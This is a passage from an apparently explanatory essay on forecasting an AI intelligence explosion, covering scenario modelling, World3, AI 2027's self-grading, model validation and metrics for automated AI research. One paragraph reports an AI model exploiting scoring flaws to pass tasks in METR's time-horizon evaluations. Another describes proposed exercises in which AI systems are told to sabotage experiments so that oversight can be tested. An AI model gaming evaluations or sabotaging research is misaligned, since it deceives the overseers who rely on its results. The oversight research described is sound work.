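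The share of fast runs, 12 out of 20, depends on which cases the modeller chose, so it does not mean that a fast singularity has a 60 per cent chance. Adding two columns, for r at 2.0 and 2.2, would raise the share to 71 per cent without any new evidence about AI. A Monte Carlo forecaster has to defend the distributions behind the draws, while an exploratory modeller has to defend only the range of cases, which can still be hard. All 20 runs above leave out the deployment delay. Including it would change every entry to "never", and the government would then have to ask a different question, such as when software becomes a hundred times better.

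### Choosing a policy without choosing a future

Robust decision making applies the same idea to policy. According to Lempert and Popper, it grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s, when Robert Lempert was studying climate change and Steven Popper was studying eastern Europe's transition to market economies. Bankes was asking how imperfect models could help armies prepare for the next war rather than the last one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) combined these lines of work and applied them to sustainable development. They asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring.

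Planners first propose a strategy. The computer then searches a large set of plausible futures for ones where the strategy does badly. The planners revise or replace the strategy, and the computer searches again. Lempert (2015) called the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination" because it finds failures that the planners hadn't thought of.

A small example has three policies and four futures. The scores, from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best, are invented.

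| Policy | Progress stalls | Fast and controllable | Fast and dangerous, rivals would stop | Fast and dangerous, rivals refuse | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 90 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 10 |
| Halt now | 50 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Prepare to slow down | 70 | 65 | 50 | 30 | 54 | 30 |

A government that treats the four futures as equally likely and wants the highest average score should accelerate, since that policy averages about one point more than the next best. If it instead wants its worst outcome to be as good as possible, it should prepare to slow down, because that policy never scores below 30.

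Another way to compare policies is by regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in each future. If AI turns out to be dangerous and rivals would have stopped, acceleration scores 10 when halting would have scored 90, a regret of 80. The largest regret is 70 for halting and 40 for preparing, so preparing does best on this test too.

The average depends on how the futures are divided up. Splitting "fast and controllable" into one version with a single leading company and another with several, each with the same scores as the original, raises acceleration's average to 64 and preparation's to 56. Such a split doesn't change the result of the worst-case rule, but one extreme future can make that rule useless. If the government adds a future in which every policy scores 0, all three policies have a worst case of 0 and the rule can't rank them.

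Calculating which beliefs would favour which policy is often more useful. Suppose the two dangerous futures are as likely as each other, and so are the other two. Acceleration then has the best average if the combined chance of the dangerous futures is below 52 per cent. Preparation is best from 52 to 73 per cent, and halting is best above that. Two officials who put the combined chance at 20 and 40 per cent would not need to settle their disagreement before choosing a policy, since both figures favour acceleration. They would need to if their estimates were 40 and 60 per cent, because the higher figure favours preparation.

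Lempert also recommends adaptive strategies, which change in response to new information. A government might let AI development continue but commit to slowing it once AI does half of all AI research. Adaptive strategies suit a slow problem like a falling water table better than an intelligence explosion, which may follow the warning too quickly for the government to act.

### World3 and the limits to growth

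The best-known exploratory simulation, World3, came two decades before Bankes named the method. The Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, scientists and officials, asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the long-term consequences of growth. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. World3 built on earlier work by the engineer Jay Forrester and simulated the world as a whole from 1900 to 2100.

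World3 consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows that fill or drain them. The main stocks are population, industrial capital such as factories and machines, farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Two loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more capital produces more output, part of which is invested in new capital. Other loops slow growth. As the richest ores run out, mining takes a larger share of capital and leaves less for investment. Pollution lowers harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay of years, so the simulated economy can pass its limits before anything slows it down.

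In what Meadows and colleagues called the standard run, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century, then falls as resources become expensive. Population keeps rising for some time, then declines as food and health services deteriorate. When the initial resources are doubled, industry grows for longer, and pollution causes the collapse instead. A run that combines abundant energy, recycling, pollution controls, higher farm yields and better birth control still does not sustain growth until 2100. Runs settle into a stable state only if people also deliberately limit births and investment, and starting those policies in 2000 instead of 1975 is too late to achieve it.

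Extra resources helped so little because use kept growing. A stock that would last S years at today's rate of use lasts only ln(1 + gS)/g years if use grows at a yearly rate g. In 1970, known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at that year's rate of use. With use growing by 3.9 per cent a year, they would have lasted 20 years, and five times as much oil would have lasted 50.

### The quarrel over World3

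The economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's earlier model, World2, in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that Forrester had based none of its relationships on empirical studies. The model also left out technological progress and gave people no way to replace a scarce resource with a plentiful one. When Nordhaus added both, living standards no longer had to collapse. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested single equations against raw data in which everything else was changing too. Nordhaus extended his criticism to World3 in 1992.

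A group at the University of Sussex, led by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt, examined World3 in 1973. They let resource supplies and pollution control improve by one or two per cent every year, instead of once, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Freeman called the model "Malthus with a computer" because he thought its pessimism came from its assumptions.

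This choice makes a large difference in the oil example. If each unit of output needs 2 per cent less oil every year, the growth in oil use falls from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent, and the fivefold stock lasts 72 years instead of 50. If efficiency improves so fast that oil use falls by 1 per cent a year, all future use equals 100 years of use at today's rate. The stock holds 155 years' worth, so it never runs out. As in the software feedback loop, the outcome depends on the relative size of two rates, here output growth and efficiency improvement, and a modest change in either can turn collapse into growth.

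Meadows and colleagues doubted that technology could keep improving exponentially without cost or delay. They also replied that the runs were not predictions. They had written in the book that the graphs showed tendencies in the system's behaviour, not exact values for particular years. This describes most of their work fairly, but they weakened their defence by writing in the book's opening conclusions that if growth trends continued unchanged, "the most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. That is a conditional forecast with a rough probability, and exploratory runs cannot establish that probability.

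Critics such as the journalist Ronald Bailey later dropped the condition and reported that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted the exhaustion of oil by 1992. That date comes from adding the book's 20-year figure for known reserves to its publication year, 1972. The same table gave 50 years for a stock five times as large. Even Lempert and colleagues, who spent their careers separating exploration from prediction, included the book in a list of failed predictions, which also contained the claim that people would never fly.

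Readers had similarly mistaken von Foerster's conditional doomsday date for a prediction. In both cases the presentation made the mistake easy. World3's modellers called one run "standard" and presented it first, so the others looked like departures from it. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on a first estimate when they work from a single scenario. Modellers could reduce the problem by publishing all the runs in one chart, with lines of equal thickness.

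Later comparisons with data have revived the book's reputation. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared three of the original runs with figures for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2020 Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, published a comparison of newer data with runs of a revised World3. This time the closest fits were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

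These results give some support to World3 as a description of growth, but little evidence about collapse. Turner's data end before output in the standard run turns down, and almost any model of a growing economy would have shown growth in those decades. Herrington's two best-fitting runs also stay close together until about the present and separate afterwards, so half a century of data had not shown which of them the world was following.

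### What the written scenarios set out to do

A written scenario follows one course of events, like a single run of a simulation. *AI 2027* describes how coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model, so neither country dares to slow down, and the story then splits into two endings.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the writers' most likely one, not their median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that roughly one future in five moves faster.

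The most likely year for the explosion can still be quite unlikely. Suppose someone gives it a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years or "never". The most likely year is 2027, but a title with that date in it wouldn't show that there is an 80 per cent chance the explosion doesn't happen then, or that the median is 2029.

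The group's next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", which Larsen, Dean and colleagues call a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to stop a race that would have produced superintelligence in 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side accepts that the other could destroy its AI computers. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead.

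Larsen and colleagues do treat part of the story as a forecast. They don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they predict that it would have roughly the effects they describe. Nobody will be able to check this prediction unless governments carry out something close to the plan. Meadows and colleagues had made a similar conditional claim about the world economy.

### Making the pieces fit

Writing a story requires putting separate assumptions on one timeline. Suppose one expert expects AI to take over AI research in March and reach superintelligence by December. Another expects the first serious accident in June to bring an immediate treaty. A third estimates that inspectors would need 18 months to start work. Each view is reasonable on its own, but together they imply that inspectors would start work a year after superintelligence arrives, too late to prevent it.

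The AI Futures Project calls this kind of test scenario scrutiny. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many AI policies fail the test, because anyone who tries to write a plausible story in which the policy improves the world soon runs into difficulties. According to *AI 2040*, one reason people seldom do this is that it may make their own proposals look bad, and applying it to a rival's takes a lot of work for little gain.

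The test is good at finding contradictions, but passing it is weaker evidence than failing it. The people who wrote Plan A also decided how China, the companies and the AI systems respond to it, so a story in which the plan works shows at most that success is possible. An opponent who could insert an awkward event every few pages would test the plan harder. The other players in a tabletop exercise partly fill this role.

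The group acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through rival plans in nearly as much depth. This makes the plans hard to compare. The group looked for flaws in Plan A and found some, but a two-page proposal can seem sound because nobody has worked out what would happen in its third year.

### More detail, less probability

Each added detail makes a story less probable, as in the earlier five-step storyline, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that it can also make the story more convincing. In 1982 they asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations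 would then break off. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, although relations break off in every case where both events happen.

The same arithmetic applies to a story like *AI 2027*. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
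|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder arrives in 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 50% | 10% |
| China steals the leading model in the meantime | 50% | 5% |
| The United States then cuts safety tests to stay ahead | 70% | 3.5% |

The story in the last row is about a third as likely as the one in the second, though a reader may find it more believable because the theft and the cut in testing supply a motive.

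Critics sometimes take this objection too far by multiplying the separate probabilities of a scenario's steps, although the steps in a good scenario make one another more likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a theft by China, and the United States would cut safety tests with a probability of 70 per cent after a theft and 30 per cent otherwise. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year of a 2027 superhuman coder, whether or not there is a theft. The full story then has a probability of 3.5 per cent, but a critic who used the overall 50 per cent chance of a cut would get 2.5 per cent. More importantly, the warning doesn't depend on the full story, because superintelligence could still arrive if the other details were wrong.

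The forecasters defend the detail in their scenario as a way of thinking. Larsen and colleagues compare their task to predicting a third world war, but with even less history to draw on. The United States military still works through a war over Taiwan in great detail, and Larsen and colleagues think both exercises are valuable. Astral Codex Ten expresses the more modest hope that *AI 2027* would make a short timeline feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically where they disagreed.

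A strong defence of detailed scenarios is that they get people to be specific. Making a timeline "feel plausible" is much closer to the effect that Tversky and Kahneman warned about. Learning how AI systems could overcome an obstacle that had seemed decisive may give a reader good reason to become more confident, but vividness alone does not. Researchers could separate the two by giving half of a group a fast scenario and the other half an equally detailed slow one. If both halves became more confident in the scenario they read, much of the change would have to come from the storytelling.

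Publishing several scenarios together is a partial remedy. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, combines six critical uncertainties into five narratives. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five core scenarios with two endings each, based on how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. A handful of stories still covers few of the possible futures. Six uncertainties with only two settings each allow 64 combinations, so five narratives leave out at least 59. A computer can run all 64, but it can't supply the motives and mistakes that make a story useful to a minister.

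### Strategy for an uncertain path

In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a RAND paper published in September, Chessen (2026) applies this way of thinking to American policy on superintelligence. Chessen compares seven strategies and argues that each relies on assumptions that nobody has yet settled. Clark's (2026) detailed summary in *Import AI 473* lists the strategies and five underlying uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme.

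| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress others | A decisive lead is possible and would last |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Countries can cooperate, and people can coexist with AI |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased deployment and independent evaluation | People can coexist with AI |
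| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | Countries can restrain themselves |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Suppression works |
| Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sufficient settlements | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid iteration to produce safety | Slowing AI is more dangerous than building it |

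Five yes-or-no uncertainties allow 32 futures, and no row in the table suits all of them. Chessen therefore recommends that the United States build the ability to choose later, because committing too early or too late would remove options. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, this means spending now on AI safety research, ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, modernised security agencies and emergency plans. He thinks current American strategy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes.

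*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper from the same year, puts more weight on the worst case. It recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

Chessen's case is strongest for spending on verification, because it helps in several rows of the table. A moratorium and a joint programme both require verification, and a government planning deterrence has to know what its rivals are building. But a country can't keep every option fully open, because some undermine others. If it visibly prepares to destroy foreign data centres, it will find it harder to persuade their owners to join a consortium.

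Waiting also works only if the government can still act when it learns which future it is in. In the earlier example, preparing to slow down scored 50 and 30 in the two dangerous futures because the preparations worked. If the warning came too late, the policy would score 10 and 20 in those futures, the same as acceleration. Its average would then fall from 54 to 41, the lowest of the three, and its worst case would be as bad as the others'.

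## How a model of an unprecedented event can be tested

A government that plans to change course once it learns which future it is in needs to know how far it can trust the models it would use to find out. This takes three separate checks. Verification is checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Calibration is setting the model's parameters so that its output agrees with known data. Validation is checking that the model represents the real process well enough for a stated purpose, which is difficult for singularity models.

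### Checking the program and fitting the numbers

Verification is a matter of mathematics, so programmers can do it before any singularity happens. In the seventeen-month example, the exact solution puts software quality at 26 after a year. A program that adds up the growth in one-month steps gives only 12, while one-day steps give about 25. A programmer can keep shrinking the steps until the answer stops changing, then compare it with the exact solution if there is one. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that programmers can do such checks with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

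A model can also appear to fail a test because its results were graphed incorrectly. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared METR's measurements with the calculations behind *AI 2027*. The time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had originally published, which contained an error.

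Ho and Whitfill calibrated the idea production function by fitting λ and β to the history of AI research. The function's agreement with that history is weak evidence for it, because they chose the values to produce that agreement, much as a curve with four adjustable numbers can usually be made to pass through any four points.

Validating a model requires evidence that wasn't used to fit it. The doomsday formula failed when tested against world population after 1960. The idea production function for fully automated research has had no such test, because no company has yet fully automated its research.

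### Why a good fit is not proof

The best-known argument about the limits of such tests comes from the earth sciences. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, were responding to claims that researchers had "validated" models of groundwater and nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy, which was planning a waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, defined validation as establishing that a model reflects how the real world behaves. Oreskes and colleagues thought that nobody could establish this, for the following reasons:

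1. Verifying a model, in their strict sense, means demonstrating that it is true. That is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result.
2. Models of nature are never closed. Their inputs are incompletely known, their equations average over fine detail, and even the measurements depend on assumptions about instruments and conditions.
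3. Modellers therefore need extra assumptions to get a prediction. If the prediction fails, the main idea may be wrong, or one of the extra assumptions may be.
4. If the prediction succeeds, a different model might have made the same one. Two mistakes in the extra assumptions might also have cancelled out, often without leaving any sign.
5. Inferring that the model is true because its prediction came true is a logical fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. If someone always stays at home when it rains, finding that person at home doesn't prove that it is raining.

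Successful predictions can still confirm a model to a degree, by making it more probable, and many varied successes confirm it more than a few similar ones. Oreskes and colleagues wanted modellers to describe a fit as good, fair or poor, and to use models mainly to guide further study. They suspected that the same limits applied to many economic and artificial intelligence models.

A model's errors can easily cancel out. A hyperbola fitted to a world population of 1 billion in 1800 and 1.65 billion in 1900 gives 8.5 billion for 2024, within 4 per cent of the United Nations figure. But the same curve gives 4.7 billion for 2000, when there were 6.2 billion people, and a growth rate of 3.4 per cent a year in 2024, when the real rate was below 1 per cent. The curve was first too low and then rose too fast, and the two errors happen to offset each other around 2024.

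Oreskes and colleagues accept that the argument, taken strictly, applies to every scientific hypothesis. It is therefore no more an objection to singularity models than to an engineer's model of a bridge. The bridge model is more trustworthy because engineers have tested it often, in conditions like those in which they use it.

That comparison is much less favourable to models of self-improving AI. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five later audits of groundwater models, which found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated a major change in it. In several cases they had calibrated the model on a record too short to show the range of natural conditions. The record of AI research is also short, and people did most of the research for nearly all of that time.

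### Adequate for which purpose?

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some modellers called validation essential and others called it impossible. Part of the disagreement disappears if validation doesn't mean proof. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that climate models should be evaluated for their adequacy for a particular purpose. For example, a road map that doesn't show hills is adequate for finding the next town but not for planning a canal.

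Oreskes and colleagues had already seen a difficulty with this approach. Somebody has to decide what counts as adequate, and a modeller who can't meet a standard may be tempted to lower it. A waste model may be adequate for showing that a repository complies with the regulations, but compliance is little reassurance if the regulations are inadequate. It therefore seems better for someone other than the modeller to set the purpose and the standard before seeing the results. A model still seems to need a purpose, because without one there is no way to say which errors matter.

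A singularity model can already serve some purposes well. It can show what follows from a set of assumptions, which requires only correct mathematics. For example, the proof that a fixed deployment delay rules out a singularity doesn't depend on future data. Using a model to choose what to measure next is a little harder, because a model that omits an important bottleneck gives researchers no reason to measure it. Forecasting AI progress a year ahead is harder still, but forecasters can test their predictions every year.

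Predictions of when a singularity will happen, or how far AI will get before the acceleration ends, depend on how research progresses when machines do all of it, and no available evidence comes from that situation. A government might need a less exact answer, such as whether requiring three months of tests before each new system is put to work would slow an intelligence explosion. A model could be years out on the date and still be adequate for comparing outcomes with and without the requirement, provided its errors affected both in much the same way.

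### Tests available in advance

One test is to hide recent data, fit the model to older data and see whether it reproduces what happened next. For AI, this can show whether the assumed link between computing power and ability held outside the years used to fit it. It seems better to compare several quantities at several dates, because the hyperbola through 1800 and 1900 would have passed a test on the 2024 total alone. Modellers also know roughly what the hidden data look like, so they may have discarded equations that would have failed. The main limitation is that past data cannot show what happens after people leave the research process.

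Predicting nearer events removes the benefit of hindsight, but it helps to test rival models only if their predictions differ. Suppose someone thinks a strong-feedback model and a weak-feedback model are equally likely to be right. If the strong model gave a 60 per cent chance of a certain speed-up by next year and the weak model gave 30 per cent, seeing the speed-up raises the strong model's probability from 50 to 67 per cent. If both gave 60 per cent, the probability stays at 50 per cent. An accurate forecast of a company's revenue may therefore provide almost no evidence about an intelligence explosion.

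Comparing independently built models is a good way to find mistakes. If two programs get the same inputs and produce different results, at least one misrepresents the world or contains a bug. Matching results are less informative because several of the large simulators share assumptions or data. If every model omits the same bottleneck, comparing them will not reveal it.

The most relevant test would be to measure the parameters directly. A company could give several similar teams the same computing power but different numbers of automated researchers. If doubling the researchers made progress 1.41 times as fast, λ would be 0.5, and if only 1.1 times as fast, λ would be 0.14. The experiment could not show whether λ would stay the same if the number of researchers increased ten-thousandfold.

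A parameter can also be measured carefully on the wrong task. A retrospective on Cotra's and Davidson's models, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that both were close on spending and the price of computing but had algorithms improving by about 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at the lower rate and a little over six at the higher one. Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of how much computing power it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks like that one and tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

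### The same record with opposite outcomes

Two models can both fit all the evidence available today even though only one predicts an explosion. Suppose that in both, AI does its share of a research project in almost no time. In the first model, every part of the project can be automated. In the second, 5 per cent of the original project time is spent waiting for training runs and experiments, which automation cannot shorten. The table shows how many times faster research goes as AI takes over more of the project.

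| Share of the automatable work done by AI | Research speed, no waiting | Research speed, 5% unavoidable waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

METR could estimate only that progress at Anthropic was between about 1.3 and 3 times its historical pace. With measurements that uncertain, nobody could tell the two models apart at 50 per cent automation, and it would be difficult even at 90 per cent. At full automation, however, research can keep getting faster in the first model, while in the second it never exceeds 20 times its speed without AI, so progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

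In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes a common sceptical argument. He says people should become more sceptical of an intelligence explosion because nobody had observed a sustained, self-driven improvement of AI in the sixty years since Good's article, and performance had risen smoothly with computing power. This record is good evidence against any model that implied an explosion by 2025, but hardly evidence against a model in which the explosion starts only when AI does nearly all the research, since that model also implies smooth progress until then.

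El Louadi's figures on diminishing returns are also affected by the maximum score on the test he uses. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, even if AI is still improving quickly. He was also writing in November 2025, before Anthropic reported that AI was completing a quarter of the company's research and development work.

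### How the forecasters graded AI 2027

The most detailed test of a singularity scenario against real events is the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. For each numerical prediction about 2025, the group estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A value of 1 meant they were on schedule, and 0.5 meant half the predicted pace. The group's overall estimate, about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, is a rounded summary of several averages that ranged from 58 to 66 per cent.

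These averages gave each category of prediction, such as computing power or revenue, the same weight. If the group had weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was growing mostly as expected. The group considered computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. That view is reasonable, but the choice of weights changed the result about as much as a year of new evidence might.

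The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion, but its valuation reached 500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year. According to the group's grading, it rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted increase.

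*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, was more favourable and called the same prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 per cent at the end of September, about a month late. It also gives the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80 per cent, while the AI Futures Project gives it 74.5. The higher scores probably allow the system several attempts at each problem. When a prediction doesn't specify such conditions, graders can disagree about how close it was.

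The grade for how much AI speeds up software research is even harder to interpret, because it in effect compares two of the forecasters' own judgements. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the scenario's start, so progress appeared to be well behind. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it wished it had better estimates of this speedup.

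The qualitative predictions did better, and the group judged most of them to be on schedule. Some were easy to get right, and the group admits that its description of how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out. It also recorded a clear miss. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now puts the lead at no more than two months.

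In August 2026 the forecasters graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of its pace, with about 75 per cent as a working figure. AI progress may have picked up, but the group had also removed some predictions from the set: the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. The forecasters also thought China had probably not yet pooled its AI companies' work as it does in the scenario.

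The same group wrote the predictions, chose which ones to count, estimated some of the outcomes and decided how to average them. Nothing suggests that it graded itself dishonestly, and it published several results that made it look bad. Still, it would be better if outsiders did the grading, under rules written before the results were known. Even then, a pace of 75 per cent tests mainly the early part of the scenario, in which people still do most of the research. The scenario could run slightly late for two years and still be either right or wrong about the explosion.

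### Other forecasts and expert panels

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outside assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. The scorecard lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade in importance), two as open and two as too early to grade. It also specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to explain away awkward results later. However, the predictions listed as on track could still prove wrong, and eight predictions by one person are a small sample.

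Panels of forecasters provide larger samples. AI Digest surveyed people for their predictions about AI in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their accuracy. The respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting it to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year when it reached 81. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

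The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, reported the opposite error in 2026. Recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to distrust the experts' slower forecasts, but not to replace them with the fastest available, because a panel can underestimate test scores and still be right that useful work lags behind them. Nobody has graded any panel on forecasting an intelligence explosion, and skill at forecasting ordinary years may not carry over.

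### What a time horizon measures

A model's inputs need checking as well as its outputs, and one of the most important inputs is the time horizon. To measure it, METR gives an AI system tasks that take people different lengths of time, fits a curve to its success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This works well when the system fails many of the longer tasks, but if it succeeds at most of them, the crossing point lies beyond the range of METR's tasks.

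In a simplified example, a system succeeds at 90 per cent of one-hour tasks and 70 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Extending the usual S-shaped curve through these two points gives a 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, of about 30 hours. If the system instead succeeds at 80 per cent of the eight-hour tasks, the horizon is about 280 hours. If there are 20 eight-hour tasks, scoring two of them differently is enough to produce this change.

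A system can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so evaluators have to decide how to count such runs. METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated them. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. None of the three is simply the true horizon. A run in which the system cheated should probably count as a failure when predicting whether a company can hand over a month-long project, but a forecaster estimating the system's underlying ability might reasonably discard it.

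### Automation as the laboratories report it

Measurements of automated research come mostly from the companies automating it, which count different things. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for the share of approved code that AI writes and the share of research work it completes under high-level supervision. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. Google says that almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas uses AI to varying degrees. Statements like OpenAI's and Google's could be true of a company where everyone uses AI for only ten minutes a day.

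Even a precise figure for the share of work AI automates can mislead if it covers only one task and is applied to all research. If researchers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and AI instantly does 80 per cent of it, they save 24 per cent of their time and work about 1.3 times as fast. A simulation that used 80 per cent as the automated share of all research would give a fivefold speed-up.

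In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a wider set of measurements because tests of AI ability may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They want companies and independent organisations to track how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes on capital, such as computers, instead of people, and how many times AI systems subvert the research process. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), they also propose recording how many defects get into the work, how serious they are and how long they take to find. Companies would also run exercises in which they instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the usual oversight catches it.

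The time taken to find defects matters a great deal in a feedback loop. If a serious fault takes six weeks to find and a company puts a new system to work on research every four weeks, a faulty system can help build its successor before anyone notices. Chan and colleagues don't give a level of these numbers at which further automation should stop, and *Comprehension Audits* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also publish their own measurements without such thresholds.

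In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to officials and independent auditors. Existing rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what to report. The reports would cover the pace of algorithmic improvement, the share of research contributions that AI produces, and how much training runs, data and computing power slow the work. Auditors could also work inside certain companies.

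Some of the most useful data would show how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. These data would replace the fixed share of computing power that Whitfill and Wu had to assume when they estimated σ, but they would still come from companies that employ people.

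## Why a discontinuous change is hard to forecast

Better data from AI companies would show how AI research works now, but forecasting a singularity also requires some idea of how research and the wider world would work after a sharp break with the past. People use "discontinuity" for several kinds of break, some much easier to foresee than others.

### Jumps, new growth rates and new rules

A jump above trend is sudden progress that would otherwise have taken many years. Afterwards, the old rate of progress may resume from the higher level. A change in the rate of growth makes the curve steeper or flatter from some date onwards, and need not involve a jump. A change in the rules means that a relation that correctly described earlier data no longer holds.

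Until 1858, the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week, so anyone who knew how fast people could cross the ocean also knew how fast news could. The first transatlantic telegraph cable then carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. This was both a jump in the speed of short messages and a change in the rules, because their speed no longer depended on the speed of travel. A ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

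The rules can also change without any jump. For example, the link between output and population stopped holding after 1960, while world population kept rising smoothly.

A new growth rate is hard to notice at first. After the printing press appeared, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Ten years after such a change, output is only about 10 per cent higher than under the old trend, well within the error of most historical data. Hanson's growth modes are changes of this kind across the whole economy.

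### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology to judge how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have included the new point.

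The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The table lists six of the ten.

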